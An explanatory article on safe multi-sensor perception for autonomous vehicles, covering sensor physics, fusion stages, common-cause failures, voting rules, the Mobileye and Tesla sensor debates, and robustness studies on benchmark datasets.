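# Designing safe and secure AI perception for multi-sensor autonomous vehicles

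## How does a multi-sensor vehicle perceive, and how can that go wrong?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software can steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Most designs combine several modalities, or types of sensing: cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar (radio ranging) for the surroundings, plus a satellite receiver and inertial sensors for the vehicle's own motion. Perception software interprets the sensor data to identify objects, free space and the vehicle's own position, mostly using neural networks in current vehicles. The rest of the driving software acts on this output, so a perception error can cause the vehicle to brake incorrectly.

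### From sensor to brake

Suppose such a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h down a city street at dusk, and a pedestrian in a dark coat steps out between two parked cars 40 metres ahead. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, divide the software's work into six modules: raw data processing, perception, localization, prediction, planning and vehicle control. (They list localization separately; the broader use of "perception" includes it.)

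The pedestrian appears in the camera image as a dark smudge some tens of pixels tall. The lidar returns a few distance readings from a spot that was empty a tenth of a second earlier, and the radar returns a weak echo beside the strong ones from the parked cars. A detector, nearly always a neural network, converts this data into a list entry for a pedestrian, with a position, a size and a confidence of 0.6.

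A tracker then links such entries over time. For each object already on the list it computes where the object should be by now, in the simplest case by assuming constant velocity, and it accepts a new detection only if that detection lies close enough to the prediction. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the usual test of "close enough":

m² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

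Here z is the measurement, ẑ is the predicted measurement and S is the expected spread of the difference between them. For a measurement of two numbers, such as range and bearing, a limit of about 9.21 keeps 99 per cent of the true matches. A detection that matches no existing track starts a tentative one. Many trackers confirm a tentative track only after M hits in the last N frames, such as three in five.

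Localization supplies the vehicle's own position, which the planner needs to place the pedestrian in the right lane of a stored map. Prediction extrapolates the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, and that path crosses the vehicle's. The planner chooses a trajectory that stops short of the pedestrian, and the controller converts the trajectory into brake pressure. These modules run at different rates, so a braking command relies on data of different ages. In a drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an example, detection runs at about 30 cycles a second, the map updates at 2, the planner runs at 10 and the flight controller at 200.

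A vehicle braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres. If the chain takes half a second to detect, confirm and react, the vehicle travels another 7 metres before braking, for a total of 21. With the pedestrian 40 metres away, that leaves a margin of 19 metres. At ten sensor frames a second, the vehicle covers 1.4 metres per frame, so perception could miss the pedestrian for nearly fourteen extra frames and the vehicle would still stop in time. If the pedestrian had stepped out at 25 metres, the margin would be three frames.

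A vehicle can hit someone even when its perception works. On January 23, 2026, a child stepped out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a driverless Waymo taxi. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge. According to figures Waymo gave in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. If Waymo's account is accurate, no component missed anything. The SUV blocked the line of sight, and the only remedy would have been to drive past it more slowly.

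### What each sensor measures

A camera records the light that arrives at each pixel. It is the best sensor for identifying objects, but a single image does not directly measure distance. In the standard pinhole model, a point at sideways offset X, height Y and depth Z lands on the image at x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves the point on the same pixel, so software has to infer depth from a second camera, from motion or from the typical size of things. Cameras also depend on ambient light. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops on the lens and loss of contrast in fog among the conditions that degrade the image.

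Lidar measures the missing distance by emitting a laser pulse and timing its echo. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time. For the pedestrian at 40 metres, t is about 267 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth shifts the result by 15 centimetres. Lidar emits its own light, so dusk doesn't affect it, but the pedestrian's dark coat does. *AD²* (2026) lists poor detection of dark and mirror-like objects among lidar's drawbacks, along with low vertical resolution and gaps between scan layers. A lidar whose layers are 0.4 degrees apart puts about six rows of points on an adult at 40 metres and three at 80. Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, which further reduces the number of points, and pulses from other vehicles' lidars can add false points.

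Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and measures range, bearing and radial velocity, the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Darkness does not affect radar, and weather affects it little. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies that found negligible effects of fog and rain on radar, but moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. The same paper does not degrade its simulated radar data, because no validated model of radar degradation exists, so its benchmark cannot reveal a weakness of radar in bad weather. Water and dirt on the radar's cover do weaken the signal, according to Possenti and colleagues, who also point to interference between radars and to ghost objects produced by reflections off walls and barriers. Radar's angular resolution is also coarse. And a pedestrian who walks straight across the road has almost no radial velocity,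 so radial velocity does little to distinguish them from the parked cars beside them.

A satellite receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. Tall buildings can block or reflect these signals, and an attacker can imitate them. Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Gyroscopes measure rotation and accelerometers measure acceleration, and software adds up these measurements over time to get orientation, speed and position. Small errors add up too, so the estimated position drifts. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after time t, so an error of 0.05 m/s² amounts to 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Vehicles therefore combine the two, using inertial sensors to track position when a tunnel blocks satellite signals and satellite fixes to correct the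 drift. Many also match camera or lidar data against a detailed map.

### Where the data come together

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Designers can do this at three stages.

Early fusion combines raw data. Software projects each lidar point onto the camera image, so that pixels on the pedestrian's coat get a measured distance, and one network then processes colour and distance together. This requires knowing exactly how the sensors are positioned and angled relative to each other. If the lidar has turned by one degree since the last calibration, its points at 40 metres land 70 centimetres to the side, and the pedestrian's distance readings may end up on the parked car. A well-known method called PointPainting first runs a network over the image to label every pixel, then attaches those labels to the lidar points. *Integrating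 Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that some researchers classify this method as early fusion and others place it halfway to the next stage.

In feature-level fusion (also called "mid-level" or "intermediate" fusion), each sensor's network turns its input into features, which are arrays of learned numbers that respond to edges, surfaces and shapes. Another network then combines these arrays. For example, the camera network might respond weakly to an upright outline, and the lidar network might respond weakly to a narrow vertical surface at the same spot. Neither response alone would justify reporting a pedestrian, but the two combined may.

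Late fusion combines finished detections. The camera's detector and the lidar's detector each output a box, and a simple rule merges the two boxes if they overlap enough. The drawback is that if both detectors have already discarded their weak evidence, the rule has nothing to merge.

Late fusion can preserve separate channels, each a complete path from sensor to output that can work without the others. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which one network turns camera images into a list of objects and a separate network turns lidar points into a second list. Either list remains usable if the other sensor fails. A network that needs all its sensor inputs at once provides only one channel.

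Many current feature-level models combine their data on a bird's-eye-view grid, a map of the ground around the vehicle as seen from above. A grid covering 100 by 100 metres in half-metre squares has 200 by 200 cells, and each cell holds a list of feature values. Lidar and radar data go in easily, since they come with distances. Camera data need a conversion. In one common method the network estimates a depth d for the pixel at column u and row v, and software computes the point's position relative to the vehicle as

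T · (d · K⁻¹ · [u, v, 1]ᵀ)

where K describes the lens and T the camera's mounting position and angle. An error in d slides the features along the line of sight. If the network puts the pedestrian at 48 metres instead of 40, the camera's evidence lands sixteen cells behind the lidar's, and the two no longer reinforce each other. Other models avoid an explicit depth estimate and let each cell gather image features through attention, a learned weighting of which parts of the images matter for that cell. The grid also makes memory simple, because software can shift the previous grid by the distance the vehicle has moved and add it to the new one. A fixed grid has a cost: of one such model, the survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a poor division into cells can lose local detail. A half-metre cell is about as wide as a pedestrian.

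### Learned models and how researchers score them

In the classic pipeline, learned models are used mainly for detection and prediction, while tracking, localization and control rely on explicit equations. End-to-end designs instead use a single network to map sensor data to a planned path, or directly to steering and braking. Gammelli and colleagues argue that perceiving, deciding and acting persist inside such a network in some form, but the network may never produce a list of objects. This matters for safety because, without that list, other components have no entry for a pedestrian to check.

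The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object's box enough, often by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a test set contains 100 pedestrians and a detector reports 90 boxes, of which 80 are correct, its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. Accepting less confident detections raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Because mAP weights all misses equally, a detector that loses one pedestrian for twenty frames in a row can score the same as one that loses twenty pedestrians for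 a single frame each, although the difference matters greatly for the vehicle at dusk.

### Three causes of one missed pedestrian

As a lidar's laser ages, its pulses can lose power, shortening its range until it no longer detects an echo from a dark coat at 40 metres. This is a fault, meaning that a component does not work as specified. Possenti and colleagues divide faults in the strict sense into hardware, calibration and software faults, so a knocked sensor bracket and a software driver that crashes in the sensor's firmware also count. The remedy is to detect the faulty part and have something else take over. Many driving systems are only fail-safe, which means they respond to a fault by entering a safe state, for instance through an emergency stop. Aslam and colleagues argue that vehicles without a human fallback must be fail-operational, because a sudden stop in fast motorway traffic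 is itself dangerous. A fail-operational system keeps performing the needed function after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level. The discipline that deals with faults is functional safety, and its standard is ISO 26262.

On another evening, every component meets its specification, but the low sun shines straight into the camera. The detector was trained on few examples of dark coats against glare, and it assigns the pedestrian a confidence too low to report. This is a performance limitation, which falls under the discipline of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and its standard, ISO 21448. A different type of sensor or better training data may help, but a spare camera of the same type would not, since the same glare would blind it. It may also help to keep the vehicle out of such conditions by narrowing its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions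 in which the system is designed to drive). Regulators also use this concept. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo attaches a statement and map of the domain that the state's motor vehicle department had approved in November 2025.

The best-known crashes fit this second description. In 2016 Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a white-sided lorry turning across its path under a bright sky; as Aslam and colleagues recount, the driver did not recognize it either. A current case concerns Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, suspects that the software fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded it, and so does not warn the driver in time. Its summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to the trade publication Just Auto, the regulator also found that in several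 of these crashes the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla for more data, so the suspicion remains unconfirmed.

On a third evening, someone by the roadside aims a laser at the lidar and drowns out the real echoes. The sensor works and the weather is fine, but the pedestrian is again missing from the list of detected objects. This is a sensor attack, a deliberate act that makes a sensor or its model report something false. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, lists missed obstacles among the possible results. Replacing a part or adding more glare to the training data would not solve this problem. An attacker chooses the moment and the weak spot, so failure rates from ordinary driving cannot be used to estimate the risk. Automotive cybersecurity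 addresses such attacks by making false signals harder to inject and by testing whether the reported data are physically plausible.

Faults, performance limitations and attacks are not always easy to tell apart. The definition of a fault assumes a specification, but Aslam and colleagues note that AI-based perception has no complete one; developers supply a large dataset instead. When a trained detector misses a person in a dark coat, nobody can identify a requirement it violated, so such misses usually count as performance limitations. Causes can also combine. For example, a slightly weak lidar laser may pass every check in clear air but fail in light fog. While the vehicle is driving, sparse lidar data look much the same whether the cause is an aging sensor, fog or an attacker.

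### Why duration and distance matter

Perception makes small errors constantly, but the tracker prevents most of them from affecting braking. If the detector misses a pedestrian who already has a confirmed track, the tracker uses the motion model alone to predict the pedestrian's position, with growing uncertainty, until the detector finds them again. A person walking moves about 15 centimetres between frames, so the prediction is nearly perfect for one missed frame. A false detection that appears only once falls short of the three hits in five frames needed to confirm a track, so the planner never receives it.

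This fails when the miss is longer. After two seconds the pedestrian may have stopped, turned or started running, so the predicted position is no longer useful and the tracker deletes the track. The planner then treats the road as free. A pedestrian who has only just appeared is at greater risk, because there is no track to carry forward and every missed frame delays the first reaction. In the example, the tolerable delay is nearly fourteen frames at 40 metres and three at 25 metres.

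A detector that misses an object in one frame is likely to miss it in the next, because the cause is usually still there. A tenth of a second later, the sun is in the same place, a dark coat is just as dark and an aged laser is just as weak. If a detector missed each frame independently with probability 0.1, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. Because misses are not independent, the real probability can be much higher, and the per-frame error rate is a poor guide to the chance of a crash.

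Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, include both conditions in their model of how sensor attacks lead to collisions: the error must persist over several frames, and its effect must come close to the vehicle. Their rules are based on expert judgment, not measured rates, but they illustrate how a tracker can also prolong an error. Once a false object has a confirmed track, the same memory that retains a pedestrian through missed detections will retain the false object through frames in which no sensor reports it. Zhang and colleagues analyze only the modular pipeline. An end-to-end network may have no separate tracker, and how long an error persists in one depends on what information the network has learned to retain.

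## When does adding a sensor make the vehicle safer?

A second sensor makes the vehicle safer to the extent that it detects what the first one misses. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's misses come from a cause that blinds both, such as slush thrown over the whole front of the car. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. With p for the miss rate of one channel and β for the share of misses that have a common cause, the joint miss rate is

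βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is a little under 1 in a million, so the pair misses about 5.1 pedestrians in 100,000. That is about fifty times as many as independent channels would miss, but twenty times fewer than one channel alone, so the second sensor was worth having. Nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared cause. Making both channels ten times better would cut the joint rate only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent. Adding a third channel that the slush also covers would barely reduce the joint rate.

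Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive nearly the same formula, ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between the two channels' errors. They measured ρ for pairs of small image-classification networks. On handwritten letters, two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71. Changing the architecture or starting weights barely affected this, but training on separate data lowered it to about 0.58. Penalizing shared errors during training brought the correlation below 0.3, but only when the penalty was strong enough to cut average accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent. Networks that each received an image of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had a correlation of about 0.24 without any special training.

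At ρ = 0.24 and p = 0.001, a second channel would cut misses by a factor of only four. This figure does not carry over directly to cars, because the networks in the digit experiment misread roughly a fifth to a third of their inputs and because, as Gottschalk and colleagues point out, a camera and a lidar differ more than two views of a digit do. But the experiment is a good reason to expect developers to demonstrate that the channels fail independently.

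### Where shared causes come from

Different sensors can fail for the same reason. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar. Sensors mounted on the same roof have nearly the same line of sight, so a parked van can hide a child from all of them. Sensors may also share a fuse, a cooling system or a clock. If the clock that time-stamps the sensor data drifts 50 milliseconds from the one that time-stamps the vehicle's position, then at 50 km/h the software misplaces every parked car by about 70 centimetres, whichever sensor detected it.

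Possenti and colleagues add that software faults can freeze or delay data before fusion, and that calibration faults shift positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Many fusion algorithms implicitly rely on sensor errors being independent, which is a reasonable assumption when low sun blinds a camera and the radar keeps working, but not when the error lies in something all the sensors depend on.

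Two networks with different inputs can still miss the same objects if their training data have the same gaps. For example, if annotators draw boxes on camera images and software copies those boxes onto the lidar points, a person the annotators overlook in the dark will be unlabeled in both training sets. Both sets may also lack examples of people lying in the road. Weißenberg (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither camera-only nor multi-sensor cars reliably recognize unusual scenarios. An attacker can also cause a shared failure deliberately by deceiving two sensors at once.

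For these reasons, the number of sensors is a poor measure of safety. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. Neither lidar nor radar can read the colour of a traffic light, so a car with cameras, lidar and radar may have only one channel for that task. Coverage also varies around the vehicle. A car may have all three modalities facing forward but only one camera covering a rear corner.

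### Rules for combining the channels

A vehicle needs a rule for deciding whether an object exists when its channels disagree. As before, p is the chance that a channel misses a real object, and f is the chance that it reports a false one during one second of driving on an empty road. The table compares three rules for three channels, with p and f both set to 0.001. The last column assumes that 5 per cent of misses have a cause that affects all three channels.

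| The vehicle accepts an object if | Misses, independent channels | False objects, independent channels | Misses with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| any channel reports it | p³ = 1 in a billion | 1 − (1 − f)³ ≈ 3 in 1,000 | 5.0 in 100,000 |
| at least two report it | 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million | 3f² − 2f³ ≈ 3 in a million | 5.3 in 100,000 |
| all three report it | 1 − (1 − p)³ ≈ 3 in 1,000 | f³ = 1 in a billion | 2.9 in 1,000 |

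Accepting a report from any one sensor gives the fewest misses but the most phantom braking, in which the vehicle brakes for something that isn't there. In this example, the vehicle would detect a false object every five and a half minutes. Under the two-of-three rule, it would do so once every 93 hours, and less often still if the two false reports also had to agree on location. Phantom braking is also a safety problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which describes the supplier Mobileye's approach, warns that braking hard for a false object can be dangerous at high speed with another car behind.

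Requiring all three channels to agree almost eliminates ghosts, but it triples the misses, and a weak sensor adds many more. If the radar misses 5 per cent of pedestrians, any rule that requires the radar's agreement also misses at least 5 per cent, so adding the radar under such a rule makes the vehicle less safe.

The shared cause changes the choice between the other two rules. If slush covers all three sensors, no channel reports the pedestrian and no rule can recover them. Accepting any report then misses almost as many objects as two-of-three voting does, and the vehicle still gets a thousand times as many ghosts. (Ghosts can have shared causes too, which would narrow that gap.)

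BMW used two-of-three voting to illustrate the safety framework behind its first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the example that Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, work through, three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 tries may still have a small miss rate, so the method estimates the three rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss is

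p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data, to reach the same estimate by testing the finished vehicle as a whole. Werling and colleagues state that this first analysis assumes independence, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. That step matters a great deal here because a common cause behind 5 per cent of an average sensor's misses would alone contribute about 1 in 10,000, nine times the estimate. Three misses in total over 1,000 encounters are too few to show whether one miss in twenty is shared.

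The voter can also fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that voting and handover logic adds its own failure modes, which get too little attention in research on safety algorithms. For example, if a depth error places the camera's detection of a pedestrian several metres behind the lidar's, the voter may treat the two detections as different people. Each detection then has only one vote, so the two-of-three rule discards both.

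### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye has taken separate channels further than most. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings, and the company tested each in its own fleet of development cars to make sure it could drive without the other. In the finished vehicle, the camera subsystem is primary and the radar-lidar subsystem is the safety backup.

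According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a vehicle that fuses its sensors into a single model needs hundreds of millions of hours of validation data for each software update, while separate subsystems need only tens of thousands. To show directly that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, a developer needs at least that many hours of data. But the failure probabilities of independent subsystems multiply, so two that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together only once in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). If 5 per cent of failures have a common cause, however, the two fail together once in 200,000 hours, which is 500 times as often.

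The 2017 paper assumes only approximate independence, meaning that the joint failure rate of two channels is at most c times the product of their separate rates. Two-of-three voting then has a miss rate of at most 3cp², where p is the miss rate of each channel. The bound is correct, but c can grow as the channels improve. If 5 per cent of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, c is about 51 when each channel misses 1 in 1,000 and about 500 when each misses 1 in 10,000.

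The paper gives physical reasons to expect c to be small. Radar works in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which rarely cause camera errors. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but according to the paper, the camera should miss objects while the lidar reports objects that aren't there, so the two would seldom make the same mistake. The argument about radar is stronger, because fog also makes lidar miss real objects, and then camera and lidar make the same mistake.

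Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that testing a single perception system directly against a better-than-human standard would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test, because it requires counting cases where both channels miss, the rare events that the developer hoped to avoid having to count.

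Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software bugs, but less well for events that can disable both phones, such as falling into water. Training may also link the subsystems. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* describes an automatic labelling system and an offline "teacher" network that trains smaller networks for the company's products. If both subsystems learn from the same labels, an object that the labelling system overlooks will be missing from the training labels for both.

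The same presentation addresses a limit of majority voting, which only works for yes-or-no questions. Three systems that each estimate the course of a lane may produce three different curves. In Mobileye's solution, a primary system proposes a lane, a guardian judges whether the proposal is valid, and the vehicle uses a fallback system's answer if the guardian rejects the proposal. The result is wrong only if at least two of the three err. If each errs independently with probability ε, the combined error rate is about 3ε², the same as for a majority vote.

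Mobileye's design has one benefit even if its camera and radar-lidar subsystems tend to miss the same objects. If a fault disables the camera subsystem, the radar-lidar subsystem can keep the vehicle driving, provided the two don't share a power supply or computer. Separate subsystems therefore protect better against broken parts than against difficult scenes.

### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's robotaxis use cameras but no lidar or radar. The company removed radar from its cars in 2021 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). Waymo combines all three sensor types, though it has also been cutting sensors. Its sixth-generation design, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, compared with 29, 5 and 6 in the previous design. Most other manufacturers also combine several sensor types, according to Weißenberg.

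Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that additional sensors create ambiguity. When lidar or radar contradicts the camera, the software has to choose between them and may choose wrongly. Tesla also argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and a network with enough driving data should suffice. According to Mobileye, a competitor, this approach assumes that as the network receives more data from millions of cars, it will imitate human drivers better and eventually match or surpass them. Musk has also called lidar "expensive and unnecessary", and a cheaper set of sensors can go into more cars, which then collect more data.

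Adding a poor sensor makes the vehicle less safe if the software combines sensor readings crudely. A second sensor can also create ambiguity, because when two sensors disagree there is no majority. Ideal software would never do worse with an extra sensor, since it could ignore it, but real software isn't ideal. Still, leaving out the lidar removes the disagreement without correcting the camera's errors. If the camera misses a pedestrian at dusk and the lidar detects them, the software has a conflict to resolve, but without the lidar it wouldn't detect the pedestrian at all.

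More data can teach a network to recognize dark coats, but it cannot replace light that never reached the lens. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, made a related argument in an August 2026 talk. According to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, he granted that humans drive with just their eyes and that cameras would be a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. For much higher safety, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". The common-cause formula predicts such a curve because darkness and glare affect many of a car's cameras at once, and adding more cameras cannot lower the miss rate below the level this sets.

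Dolgov's example was a dust storm in Phoenix, in which lidar could identify a pedestrian while the cameras could barely see anything. This proves that such cases exist, but a single case selected by Waymo doesn't show how common they are. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that, later that month, Waymo also called the gradual development of driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". This criticism concerns Tesla's development strategy more than its sensors.

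In October, just after Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 to 11 pm, Musk said the main remaining difficulty with night driving was to avoid running over pets, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert concludes that lidar is the answer. Lidar would help, but it can miss a kitten too. If the scan layers are 0.4 degrees apart, they are 28 centimetres apart at a distance of 40 metres, and a kitten 15 centimetres tall falls between them nearly half the time. A lidar with more closely spaced layers would miss fewer kittens. For now, Tesla manages the problem by narrowing the operational design domain to exclude late-night driving.

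### What mileage can settle

By August 2026, according to Carscoops, Waymo had driven 220 million miles (about 354 million kilometres) with no one but passengers on board, and Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles (about 0.6 million kilometres). Neither total is large enough to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. If a fleet drives N kilometres without a certain kind of crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N per kilometre. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that human drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million kilometres per death, so a fleet would need to drive at least 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it does better.

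Injuries are roughly a hundred times as frequent as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes about a hundredth of the distance, or 7.5 million kilometres. Waymo passed that distance long ago, while Tesla has covered about a twelfth of it. We can therefore use field data to judge how often Waymo's vehicles injure people, but we can't yet judge much about Tesla's.

Even with equal mileage, a difference in crash rates would not show that sensors caused it, because the two fleets also differ in cities, operating hours, maps, software, computers and remote assistance. The open US investigation into Tesla crashes in poor visibility does not provide a comparison either, because a list of crashes leaves out the trips completed without a crash in the same fog or glare.

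A fairer test would change only the sensors. An operator with several types of sensor can replay its recorded drives, run each channel separately and count how many of the camera's misses the lidar shares. Objects that every channel missed at 40 metres often become obvious a second later at 25 metres, so labelling software can find them using the later frames. The replay would measure the common-cause share in the conditions where the fleet drives. It would not show how good a camera-only system can become, because a company that has always had lidar has had less reason to perfect its cameras.

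## At what stage should sensor data be combined?

An operator can replay each channel separately only if the channels can run separately. Many of the best-scoring detectors cannot do this, because they combine the sensors' data before they detect anything. There is a good reason for that. Suppose 1 in 100 of the spots that a detector examines contains a pedestrian. At one spot the camera's evidence alone raises the probability to 30 per cent, and so does the lidar's evidence alone. Two separate detectors that report only what is more likely than not will both leave this spot off their lists. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they give odds of

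(0.3 / 0.7)² ÷ (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 18 to 1

or a probability of about 95 per cent. A network that receives both pieces of evidence can learn to report this pedestrian.

### What each stage gains and gives up

Combining sensors helps most where each sensor is weak. Researchers usually measure the gain on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, a 32-beam lidar and five radars. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) compares BEVFusion, a widely used feature-level model, with a lidar-only version of the same model. Adding the cameras raised mAP by 0.014 for objects within 20 metres, 0.042 between 20 and 30 metres, and 0.073 beyond 30 metres, where few lidar points land on each object.

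Late fusion can recover part of this gain if the detectors also pass on their low-confidence detections and the merging rule combines the confidences as in the calculation above. This only works if detections with a confidence of 0.3 are correct 30 per cent of the time. Late fusion also cannot recover anything that a detector leaves off its list.

Early and feature-level fusion are more accurate than late fusion but depend more on calibration. Early fusion tolerates calibration errors of only a few pixels, feature-level fusion on a bird's-eye-view grid tolerates errors smaller than a grid cell, and late fusion tolerates errors that are small compared with the object.

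The fusion stage also affects what happens when a sensor's data are lost. Late fusion still has the other detector's list of detections. An early or feature-level fusion network receives incomplete input, and its output depends on whether its training included such input.

Late fusion is the easiest to diagnose. When the vehicle misses a pedestrian, engineers can read the two detectors' object lists and see which detector failed. A feature-level model doesn't produce a separate list for each sensor. Engineers can rerun the recording with one sensor's features set to zero, but a network that wasn't trained on zeroed features may fail for that reason alone.

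| | Early fusion | Feature-level fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence from two sensors | Usable | Usable | Usable only if both detectors report it |
| Tolerable calibration error | A few pixels | About a grid cell | A fraction of the object's size |
| Output after losing one sensor | Depends on training | Depends on training | The other sensor's list |
| Finding the cause of a miss | Hard | Hard | Compare the lists |

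### When one sensor does nearly all the work

A fused model can come to rely mainly on one type of sensor, a problem called modality dominance. Training reduces the model's average error on recorded drives, and every sensor works in nearly all of those recordings. If the model learns to locate most objects from lidar alone, little error remains to train it to use the cameras. If the lidar then fails, the vehicle loses most of the benefit of having several types of sensor.

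A simplified model might score an object as 0.9 times the lidar evidence plus 0.1 times the camera evidence, and report anything above 0.5. If both sensors detect the object perfectly, the score is 1.0. Without the camera, the score is 0.9 and the model still reports the object. The score falls to 0.1 without the lidar, so the model misses the object even though the camera has a perfect view of it.

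In some models, one sensor dominates by design. TransFusion first proposes objects from lidar data and then looks up image evidence for each proposal, so without lidar it has no proposals to check. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists TransFusion's mAP on nuScenes as 0.669 with both sensors, 0.616 without cameras and 0.000 without lidar.

Losing only part of the lidar data can reveal the same weakness. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, removed all lidar data outside a 120-degree sector and left the six cameras running. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.220. If objects were spread evenly around the car, a model that worked normally inside the sector and found nothing outside it would keep a third of its score, or 0.228. So BEVFusion apparently detected almost nothing where it had cameras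 but no lidar, even though detectors that use only cameras reach about 0.37 to 0.42 on the same dataset.

Models that combine a camera with radar rely mainly on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on nuScenes: two object detectors, CRN and RADIANT, and three models that estimate the distance of each pixel. They altered the front camera's images in eight ways. Three were blurs like those caused by dirt on a lens, and four were motion blurs, which an attacker can produce by disturbing the camera's stabilizer with sound. The eighth simulated an extra lens held in front of the camera. In separate tests, they falsified radar distances, added ghost points or removed real ones.

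Strong blur cut CRN's mAP by 25 per cent, from 0.473 to about 0.35. In the radar tests, which started from a different baseline, removing 70 per cent of the radar points cut CRN's mAP by only 3 per cent, from 0.575 to 0.559. Among the distance models, Cam&mmWave was the worst affected. The mildest vertical motion blur raised its average error by 251 per cent, from 2.0 to 7.2 metres, and raised the errors of the other two models by roughly 50 and 100 per cent. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points raised Cam&mmWave's error by less than 3 per cent.

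The loss ahead of the car was probably much greater than the overall 25 per cent. Five of the eight alterations, at full strength, left CRN at 0.353 or 0.354, and the same five left RADIANT at 0.271 or 0.272, down from 0.363. Both detectors' scores therefore fell by a quarter and then levelled off. Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera, so we would expect this pattern if about a quarter of the score came from objects ahead of the car and the detectors missed nearly all of them. This is an inference, because they do not report a separate score for the front view. If it is right, the detectors found almost nothing ahead of the car even though the radar was working.

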